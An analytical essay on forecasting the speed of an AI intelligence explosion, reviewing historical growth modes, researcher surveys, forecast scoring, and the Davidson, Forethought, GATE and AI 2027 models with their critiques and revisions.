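Other authors look for precedents in the history of the world economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, describes two million years of output as three phases, each with a roughly constant doubling time. Output doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 900 years once they farmed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short note to a mailing list, Hanson puts the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years.

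By these figures, farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. Hanson summarises this as a hundredfold increase each time. Another such increase would cut the doubling time from 15 years to about 55 days. Hanson also noticed that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each phase, which is about eight doublings. At 15 years each, eight doublings take 120 years. The industrial phase had lasted about a century by 1998, so on this pattern the next phase would be due within decades.

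Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase with a doubling time of days. The mailing-list note gives a range of one month to four years. At the slow end, growth would be less than four times faster than today, so Hanson's forecasts range from an unrecognisable economy to one that grows a little faster than the fastest-growing countries have.

The pattern rests on two transitions, with ratios of 60 and 250. That is too little data to show how much such ratios vary or whether there will be a third transition. The pattern also isn't evidence about AI in particular, because Hanson's argument would apply equally to any technology that started a new phase.

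The data are a further problem, since there are no records of world output from the Stone Age. An early version of Hanson's paper explains that the series came from the economist Brad De Long, who joined modern output figures to population estimates for much earlier periods. It adds that Hanson then revised the series to match newer estimates of prehistoric population. For most of the two million years, the "output" is therefore population multiplied by an assumed income per person. An essay on long-run growth from Open Philanthropy raises the question of how anyone knows the size of ancient populations. Researchers infer it from sparse evidence, so an error in one early estimate can change the length and growth rate of a whole phase.

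The objection is stronger against the exact doubling times than against the broad pattern. Growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it, and no plausible revision of the prehistoric figures would reverse that. In a report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson concludes only that growth has sped up greatly before, so someone who doesn't understand why should give some probability to its happening again. Growth has also been roughly constant since about 1900, as Davidson notes, so the same history is a precedent for long periods without acceleration too.

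Using these figures in a takeoff argument also means applying them to AI progress, although Hanson's doubling times are for everything the world produces, including food and buildings. AI software could improve very quickly for years before world output doubled within months, because factories and power stations take time to build.

### What surveys ask AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have a long history, and their results depend heavily on how they define the event being forecast. The table shows the year by which respondents, in aggregate, thought there was a 50% chance that the event would have happened.

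| Survey took place in | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2019 | Machines can do all or almost all tasks that people do now | 2060 |
| 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help | 2047 |
| 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

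The first row comes from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Its paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), carries the date of a recent upload and could be mistaken for a new survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, whereas 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. People at such a conference already believe general AI is worth working on. They were also the most eager to reply, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that they gave the earliest dates.

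The 2019 survey is one of the few that questioned earlier participants again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers who had also taken part in a 2016 survey moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Even so, these researchers showed no sign of expecting the rapid progress that began soon afterwards.

The last two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey cited most in takeoff arguments. For this survey, Katja Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% (2,778 people) took part. The sample is large, but researchers with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to reply.

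The survey's most relevant question for takeoff asks respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to estimate the chance that global technological progress will become dramatically faster, for example ten times faster, within two years. The median answer was 20%.

This figure means that half of the researchers put the chance of an explosion at 20% or lower, not that a fifth of them expect one. It also assumes that the machines already exist, so it isn't a forecast that an explosion will happen by any particular date. The two years begin very late, when AI can do every task in every field. In most takeoff arguments, progress speeds up once AI can do AI research, which could happen well before then. The question therefore doesn't cover an intelligence explosion that came before the survey's starting point and produced those machines. It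 also covers technology in general, which may respond more slowly than AI itself.

The 69-year gap between the last two rows shows the effect of wording most clearly. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet respondents gave a later date for occupations. Respondents also give later dates when asked how likely an event is by a given year than when asked in which year it will reach a given probability. This source of error is larger than most disagreements among experts, and a headline that quotes 2047 without the question leaves it out.

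Grace and colleagues ran the survey in 2023, before reasoning models and coding agents. More recent views come mainly from individual forecasters, many of whom draw on the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their forecast dates in November after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Scoring forecasts

Scoring a probability requires knowing what happened. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano would score 0.44 if this happened and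 0.11 if it didn't. Someone who said 5% would score 0.90 or 0.0025, respectively.

One outcome is weak evidence of who had the better judgement. If the year passes without such AI, a reader who began with equal trust in both forecasters should favour the sceptic by only 1.4 to 1, because Christiano also thought that outcome more likely than not. If such AI does appear, the reader should favour Christiano by almost 7 to 1. If AI companies deliberately slow down, the forecast can't be scored, because Christiano made it on the condition that they wouldn't.

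A forecaster's accuracy is easier to judge from many forecasts than from one. If an accurate forecaster gives each of 60 events a one-in-three chance, about 20 should happen. But an intelligence explosion would happen at most once, so a forecaster's record must come from other questions, and skill at those may not carry over. Someone who forecasts by extending trends can score well for years until a trend breaks, and an intelligence explosion would be such a break.

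Near-term questions can still test the reasoning behind a long-term forecast. Several have already had surprising answers, with AI doing worse than predicted on some and better on others. Experts predicted that AI would save programmers more than a third of their time in METR's first trial, but the programmers became slower. Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 looked much too low by early March.

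The most useful questions are those on which people with rival views disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted on 27 November, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam. Erdil also expects it to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Checking both predictions at the end of 2027 would test Erdil's sense of what AI can do, but it wouldn't distinguish Erdil's view from that of someone who expects an intelligence explosion, since that person would predict at least as much. A better test is a prediction by the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation of the economy is 2040, but that is a different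 event, so both forecasts could be right.

Scoring a forecast also requires the forecaster's exact words. In his introduction to the debate, Patel says Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the conversation, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance, over the next three years, of a feedback loop driven by software alone. Patel's introduction uses the top of the range, shortens the period by most of a year and describes a somewhat different event.

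### Patel and Erdil in late 2026

Patel and Erdil follow AI closely and know much of the same evidence, but they reach different conclusions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

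Patel starts with signs that AI already speeds up AI research, including METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

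The company figures are weaker evidence than METR's. Spending on agents shows that researchers find them worth using, but not how much they speed up research. The share of work that Claude leads depends on what counts as leading, and it could rise steeply even if the pace of discovery changed little.

Patel relies at least as much on mathematics, where models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel concedes Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but argues that AI companies mainly want methods that work and can do without new theory. Persistence and wide knowledge could therefore achieve more in AI research than in mathematics. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining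 known ideas.

The analogy is good evidence that AI can search for solutions faster than experts expected. It is weaker evidence about the resources needed to check them. A computer can verify a finished proof with little computation, but a new training method may need a large experiment before anyone knows whether it works. How much this matters depends on how reliably small experiments predict the results of large ones.

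In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and doesn't see such progress. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits them in ordinary office jobs. So the essay's forecast depends on AI research being unusually well suited to what the models can do, not on AI already being able to replace most workers.

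In the debate, Erdil argues that the evidence does not justify high confidence that software could keep improving over many orders of magnitude while compute and data not generated by AI stay roughly fixed. An earlier study of chess engines that Erdil co-wrote weakly supports this view, since it estimated the returns to research at slightly below 1.

None of the evidence Patel cites directly contradicts this doubt. Anthropic's acceleration took place while its compute was growing, and the mathematical results show what AI can discover but don't show how those discoveries would compound in a laboratory that couldn't buy more chips. But Erdil's 10–20% isn't based on a calculation. Someone else who found the same evidence insufficient could give 5% or 40%, depending on how likely they thought an explosion was before looking at any data. Randomising compute budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose,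 would do more to resolve this disagreement than another year of faster benchmark gains.

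## Simulation models and scenarios

A takeoff simulation combines several of the estimates discussed so far into one calculation. One equation gives the pace of research for a given amount of labour and compute. Another gives the share of research that AI can do at a given level of ability, and others describe how compute and spending grow. A computer starts from today's values and works forward in small steps. In each step, the improved AI adds to the research labour for the next.

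Nobody knows the right value of most parameters, so modellers usually give each one a range. The computer draws a random value from every range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting distribution of dates or speeds shows what the ranges and equations imply together, which is hard to work out in one's head. But if the ranges are guesses, the probabilities are guesses too, and the simulation can't produce an outcome that the equations rule out, however many times it runs.

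### Davidson's model of 2023

Forethought's simulation and the forecasts behind *AI 2027* both draw on a model that Davidson published in January 2023, while at Open Philanthropy. That model adds two feedback loops to Cotra's 2020 forecast. As AI improves, it attracts more investment and does a growing share of the research on chips and software.

Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Astral Codex Ten counts sixteen main parameters and about fifty additional ones in his model. In the central scenario, takeoff lasts about three years, human-level AI arrives in 2043, and significantly superhuman AI follows within a year.

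A worked example shows why the loop can be so strong. Suppose 20,000 researchers need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years. By the time human-level AI exists, the easy discoveries have been made, and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A company that has just trained such an AI could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of its training hardware. The next doubling would take about two weeks, rounded up to a month in the example. The factor of 100 is an assumption, and if it were 10,000, the doubling would take four years.

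The example leaves out bottlenecks. In the full model, Davidson sets the elasticity of substitution at about 0.67, based on similar cases in economics, so extra AI labour helps less and less when other inputs are scarce.

### The gap between 20% and 100%

The length of takeoff depends mainly on the effective-compute gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task and the amount needed to train AI that can do 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take four years to cross. Crossing it in three years would require growth of about 20-fold a year, which in the model comes from extra investment and AI's own research.

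Davidson used indirect arguments, not measurements, to estimate the gap in training compute between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them. The estimate ranges from one to nine orders of magnitude, with the most weight around four. For the upper end, Davidson started from the distance between the AI of the time, at about 10²⁴ operations, and the 10³⁵ or so that Cotra's work suggested for human-level AI, which is eleven or twelve orders of magnitude. Davidson then subtracted three because existing AI seemed far from doing 20% of jobs. The lower end comes from comparing people. Someone of modest ability can perhaps do 20% of jobs, and human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 covered about two orders of magnitude and seemed smaller than the step from 20% to 100%, which suggested a gap above two.

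One of the report's reviewers thought the gap was probably the most important input, but that much of the evidence for it was irrelevant. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer objects in particular to evidence about how much extra compute takes an AI from beginner to champion in a single field, such as Go. The gap is between the easiest and the hardest useful task across all fields. The range within one field can overstate this gap, because only the best Go players earn a living from the game, or understate it, because some other field may be much harder for AI.

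The reviewer also objected to averaging several lower bounds. If three arguments show that the gap is at least one, two and four orders of magnitude, then it is at least four, and an average of 2.3 contradicts the third argument. By this reasoning, takeoff could be slower than Davidson estimated. But the reviewer also thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be much faster, because some new trick, perhaps building on step-by-step written reasoning, could cause a leap that the model can't represent. Reasoning models later sped up progress on benchmarks but didn't cause a sudden jump to human-level AI.

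Few readers would notice another assumption in the model's code, which calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from two numbers, the requirement for 100% and the gap. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute but leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, the code lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks about twelvefold. The simulated investors then notice AI's potential about two and a half years earlier, although the user's view of the easy tasks has not changed.

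Past trends in hardware and software support the model's growth rates, but not the two inputs that matter most: the compute requirement for human-level AI, which largely sets the date, and the gap, which largely sets the speed. Astral Codex Ten found that changing a single input usually moved the date but didn't prevent an explosion, unless bottlenecks or limits on parallel work were extremely strong. Davidson's conservative values, which change many inputs at once, did prevent one.

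### A default value in GATE

Later models reuse published estimates, sometimes in a form that is easy to misread. For example, Epoch AI's GATE model has a default software-returns parameter of 0.32, which is 0.4 divided by 1.25. The 1.25 is the value of r that GATE takes from Erdil and colleagues. Since r = λ/β, the 0.32 appears to be β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder, with λ set at 0.4.

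GATE's parameter value of 0.32 corresponds to an r of 1.25, which implies that progress accelerates. A reader who mistook 0.32 for r would conclude that GATE assumes strongly diminishing progress. With Erdil and colleagues' chess estimate of 0.83 for r, the parameter would be 0.48 and progress would slow down.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's model covers a narrower question than Davidson's. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute then stays fixed, and only software improves.

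| Parameter | Range | Median | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Surveys of researchers, lists of possible gains, a simple economic formula |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | An estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses about how far AI could surpass it |

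A fourth parameter, for the diminishing returns to parallel work, matters less. Forethought concludes that software alone has about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing at least ten years. The chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%.

The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. The model attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to advance six times as fast as before. When values are drawn from Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, 60% are above six and 17% are above 20, which is enough for ten years of progress. The simulation's unrounded results are similar, at 57% and 18%. The match is partly luck, because progress accelerates further in some runs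 and slows in others. Still, the initial speed-up alone gives nearly the same one-year probabilities without any feedback loop. The loop matters more over short periods, since ten years of progress in four months requires software to advance 60 times as fast as before, far above the highest initial speed-up.

The range for the initial speed-up comes from a handful of opinions. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much such a workforce would speed up overall progress. Their estimates averaged a factor of 5, which Forethought doubled to 10 for software alone. Their separate estimates for each source of speed-up multiplied to 14, or 28 for software. An estimate adapted from *AI 2027* gave 21, and an economic formula with assumed exponents gave 15. Forethought chose a median below all of these, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest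 improvements.

Forethought's estimate of the returns to research starts from a measured value of 1.4, but its adjustments largely determine the result. Forethought doubled the value to 2.8 because better training produces more capable models as well as more copies. It raised the estimate to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining, then lowered it to 3 because compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore. Finally, it subtracted 0.5 because discoveries should get harder before full automation arrives, which left 1.2. Without the initial doubling, the same steps would give 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

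In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. At the median values, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, or a little under two orders of magnitude, and progress then begins to slow. Forethought considers the total distance especially uncertain. Its estimate assumes that training the first such AI would take 10²⁸ operations, ten thousand times its estimate for a human lifetime of learning, and then adds guesses about how much better than a brain a learning system could be.

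Forethought also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, but this version also assumes higher returns and more room for improvement.

### How *AI 2027* dated the superhuman coder

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence that December. They published separate forecasts with it to support its dates. At the time, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

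A story this detailed is much less likely than the general development it illustrates. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland recalls putting the probability of the exact goal that the story's AI ends up with at perhaps 10% or 20%, and adds that any one such detail is unlikely.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first superhuman coder will exist. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that handles coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers.

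Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Both figures are based on METR's data, although the doubling time is a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. The horizon that a superhuman coder needs is a judgement. Lifland put it at ten years of work and Jurkovic at a month and a half, an 80-fold difference.

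Their other method, which Lifland gives more weight, starts from the point when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters, made its own estimates. The table gives each median in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
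|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger and more complex code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialist skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to roughly 43, 33 and 75 months, though medians don't add exactly. The forecasts differ most on the gaps with the least evidence. FutureSearch gives the shortest time for longer tasks, for which METR's trend provides data, and the longest for all the others. Lifland and Jurkovic also had some data on falling costs, but they estimated the remaining gaps much less rigorously.

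Each forecaster then adjusted the date for influences outside the models, giving medians of 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributes FutureSearch's later date to different views of what it would take for a company to build a superhuman coder.

### From coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long human researchers would need to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence without AI's help or extra compute. They then divide that time by how many times faster AI makes software research, a multiplier that rises along the way.

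| Step | Years for humans alone | Research multiplier, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The central estimates compress 118 years of human research into about one year, but the ranges are very wide. For the last step, the 80% interval for how long humans alone would take runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

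The multiplier of 5 comes from multiplying several guesses. If coding were almost instant, a company could concentrate its compute on its most important project, for a gain of 1.5 to 3 times. Running smaller experiments might add a factor of 1.2 to 2, reducing waste another 1.2 to 2, and running more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5. A small penalty accounts for the copies' shared blind spots. The product is 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5.

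For the superhuman researcher, the same method gave 417. They wrote that this "feels too high" and instead used two other calculations, which gave 26 and 24. They lowered the 5.8 partly because the method gave an implausible answer for the next milestone, so their sense of what was plausible affected both numbers.

The calculation that gave 26 starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same computers. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of the usual speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because researchers at leading companies depend more on compute, and estimated a sevenfold gain. They multiplied that gain by 3 for 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result because the copies would think alike. The 2.5 comes from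 a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Their summary table attributes the 40% to a survey, although it is their own adjustment. Forethought reports the survey's original result, that researchers expected to be 40% slower, but the 21-fold speed-up it cites depends on the adjusted figure. With the original figure, the sevenfold gain would be about 14-fold and the final multiplier about 50.

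The calculation that gave 24 uses the same five industry researchers and the same factor of 2.5 as Forethought's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that their two methods agreed so closely. The agreement somewhat supports the parts that differ, but if the 2.5 is wrong, both answers are wrong by the same factor.

The human-only times are just as sensitive to assumptions. The 19-year estimate follows from assuming that people would need ten years of research to build an AI equal to a typical company researcher and five more to build one equal to the best. If the second step also took ten years, the estimate would rise to 60 years.

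### The critique of June 2025

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a detailed critique of the timeline forecast and its code. The main target was the accelerating curve, to which Lifland had given a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

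4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table compares this curve with steady doublings and leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Steady doublings | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
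| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

This explains how Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 from this method despite disagreeing 80-fold about the required horizon. When a reader reran the whole simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most common date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The original version gave no uncertainty range for the 10% figure, even though it was one of the most influential inputs.

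Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon so far should also lower the probability of the accelerating curve, because the argument for it is stronger for long tasks. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. His reply answers the nanosecond test, but it doesn't show that the acceleration should be 10% per doubling. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. The physicist fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One curve reached a horizon of a few months by 2030, and the other reached an infinite horizon.

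The critique also found that the code doesn't match the text. The text fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicts that AI will match the best human in 2026. The code draws the date from each forecaster's own range instead of using that curve. Lifland's range extended to January 2031. The physicist first called this mismatch a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the text did list the ranges. A chart that the team had circulated as its prediction also did not come from the model.

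Another objection concerned AI's help with research before the superhuman coder arrives. Run backwards, the equation implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in the same part of the code. Halfway to the superhuman coder, research should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the program used 3.06. The error made the median about nine months too early.

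Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the points, promised corrections and paid the physicist $500. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

### Whether a weak model is better than none

More broadly, the physicist argued that a model should have strong theoretical support or match past data before anyone bases decisions on it, and some readers had based life decisions on *AI 2027*. Adding parameters doesn't help when there are only 11 data points. To illustrate this, the physicist drew six curves that arguably fit the data. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from within a year to never. The critique offers no rival forecast and recommends plans that would work in many futures.

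Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that nobody has the data to validate every factor that matters. A simple extrapolation avoids guessing AI's effect on research only by assuming that the effect is zero. They also argued that publishing a model shows where a forecast comes from and lets others correct or improve it. They considered theirs the least bad model available. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced it, adds that deferring to experts is not a good alternative, because they disagree and most seem not to have thought deeply about such forecasts.

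The critique supports part of this defence, because the physicist could find the arbitrary curve only because the model was published. But a model can be open to correction, and the least bad of several weak models, and still produce unreliable output. This one was useful for showing which assumptions the date depended on, but it gave readers little reason to prefer 2027 to 2032 unless they already shared the modellers' judgements about the curve and the gaps.

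One participant in the discussion suggested treating the forecast as a check that the story didn't contradict known trends, rather than as the source of the story's dates. This use is easier to defend, but the test is weak because a model with so many free parameters can fit many stories. Lifland said the modelling did more than confirm existing views. Kokotajlo had moved to a later date, 2028, largely because of it.

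### Revisions since 2025

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared. The simpler method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other method's from December 2028 to March 2030. A better equation for diminishing returns accounted for 13 of the 18 months' change in the simpler method and 8 of the 15 in the other. Monte Carlo runs can't reveal an error in an equation, because they vary only the parameters.

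The rebuilt model of December 2025 forecasts a slightly different milestone, the automated coder, reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reduced the model's dependence on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They wrote that it is unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their preferred alternative uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. In a simple version, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain must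 then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The table varies one input at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |

The uplift estimate of 1.2 comes from METR's second trial and the estimate of 4 from Anthropic's staff survey, so the dispute over how to measure uplift shifts the date by 20 months. The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys, after a correction for an unusually strong model. Lifland and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the answers would not change the trend, but that holds only if the surveys all used the same question.

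They also made a forecast from the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all three methods before seeing the results, and took the close agreement between the results as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This is a weak reason because he chose all the inputs and the methods share most of the larger model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

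They made another change that affects the speed of takeoff more than when it starts. Earlier versions let a company benefit from new algorithms without spending time training a new model. Including that time slowed takeoff and made a very fast takeoff less likely.

People can now also check the scenario's predictions against what happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, or between 58% and 84% depending on the averaging method. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70–90%. This is a better record than most critics would have expected, but it tests the scenario's early stages, which mostly extended existing trends, and not the later feedback loop.

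In August Lifland also thought the personal forecast of 2030 for the superhuman coder looked more accurate than the original model's median of December 2028. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, to 2027. They made the change because of one input, METR's estimate for Anthropic, which put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. They had not found another error in the equations.

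## How to report the uncertainty of a takeoff figure

When one new estimate can move a forecast into a different year, readers need to know how wrong the estimate could be. The interval printed beside it usually covers only the errors that are easiest to calculate.

### Five sources of uncertainty

Sampling error arises because researchers observe only some of the people, tasks or models they want to describe. METR's first trial had 16 programmers, and another 16 would have given a somewhat different result. A larger sample reduces this error, and researchers can estimate the error with standard formulas.

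Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true one. If METR's human testers are faster than typical professionals, its time horizon estimates are too short, and adding more tasks with the same testers wouldn't correct them. Analysts can include this error in an interval if they know roughly how large it is.

The choice of model matters when several equations fit the data about equally well but give different answers, as happened with the curves behind *AI 2027*. Extrapolation is a separate risk, because an equation that fits all past data may still fail outside their range. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested the standard growth model on growth of a few percent a year, far less than an intelligence explosion could produce. Readers may also be unable to see some of the evidence, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

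A statistical interval covers sampling error and sometimes measurement error, but it is calculated as if the model were correct. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018), an economics paper on public policy, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from problems that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. The latter often matter more than imprecision. For example, the US Census Bureau publishes 90% intervals for household income that cover only sampling error. The Bureau fills in missing answers by assuming that households that don't respond have incomes like those of similar households that do, and the intervals don't allow for that assumption being wrong.

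Manski proposes recalculating a survey's result with every missing answer at its lowest possible value, and then at its highest. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 15% of those invited took part, and their median estimate of the chance of explosive technological progress was 20%. Without any assumption about the other 85%, the median for everyone invited could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Such extreme answers are unlikely, so the survey is still informative. But the 20% describes the field only if the people who didn't take part think much like those who did, and we can't check that with a margin of error calculated from the replies. Manski also recommends reporting intervals based on intermediate assumptions about the missing answers.

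### How many AI researchers one company could run

The claim that one company's compute could run millions of AI researchers comes from dividing 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, which gives 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the 500,000, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. They attach no probability to this range, and they keep the 10 trillion fixed.

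The figure of 10 trillion tokens a day is also uncertain. The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), which used press reports to estimate that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It combined this with estimates of GPT-5's size and of how efficiently the chips were working, and got 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion. The 10 trillion figure is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and using the median of 19 trillion instead would raise the estimated workforce from 20 million to 38 million.

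Errors in a multiplication or division are easiest to combine on a logarithmic scale, on which a factor of ten is one unit and a factor of three is 0.48. If the two errors are independent, they will rarely both be extreme in the same direction. The combined uncertainty is then the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(1² + 0.48²) ≈ 1.11 units, or a factor of about 13

If both errors push the result the same way, the units add up to 1.48, a factor of 30. The table applies both rules to the central estimate of 20 million. It keeps the tenfold uncertainty in tokens per researcher-day and assumes that both input ranges have the same probability, such as 90%.

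| Uncertainty in tokens per day | Workforce if the errors are independent | Workforce if the errors go together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 200 million | 2 to 200 million |
| Factor of 3 either way | 1.6 to 260 million | 0.7 to 600 million |
| Factor of 10 either way | 0.8 to 520 million | 0.2 million to 2 billion |

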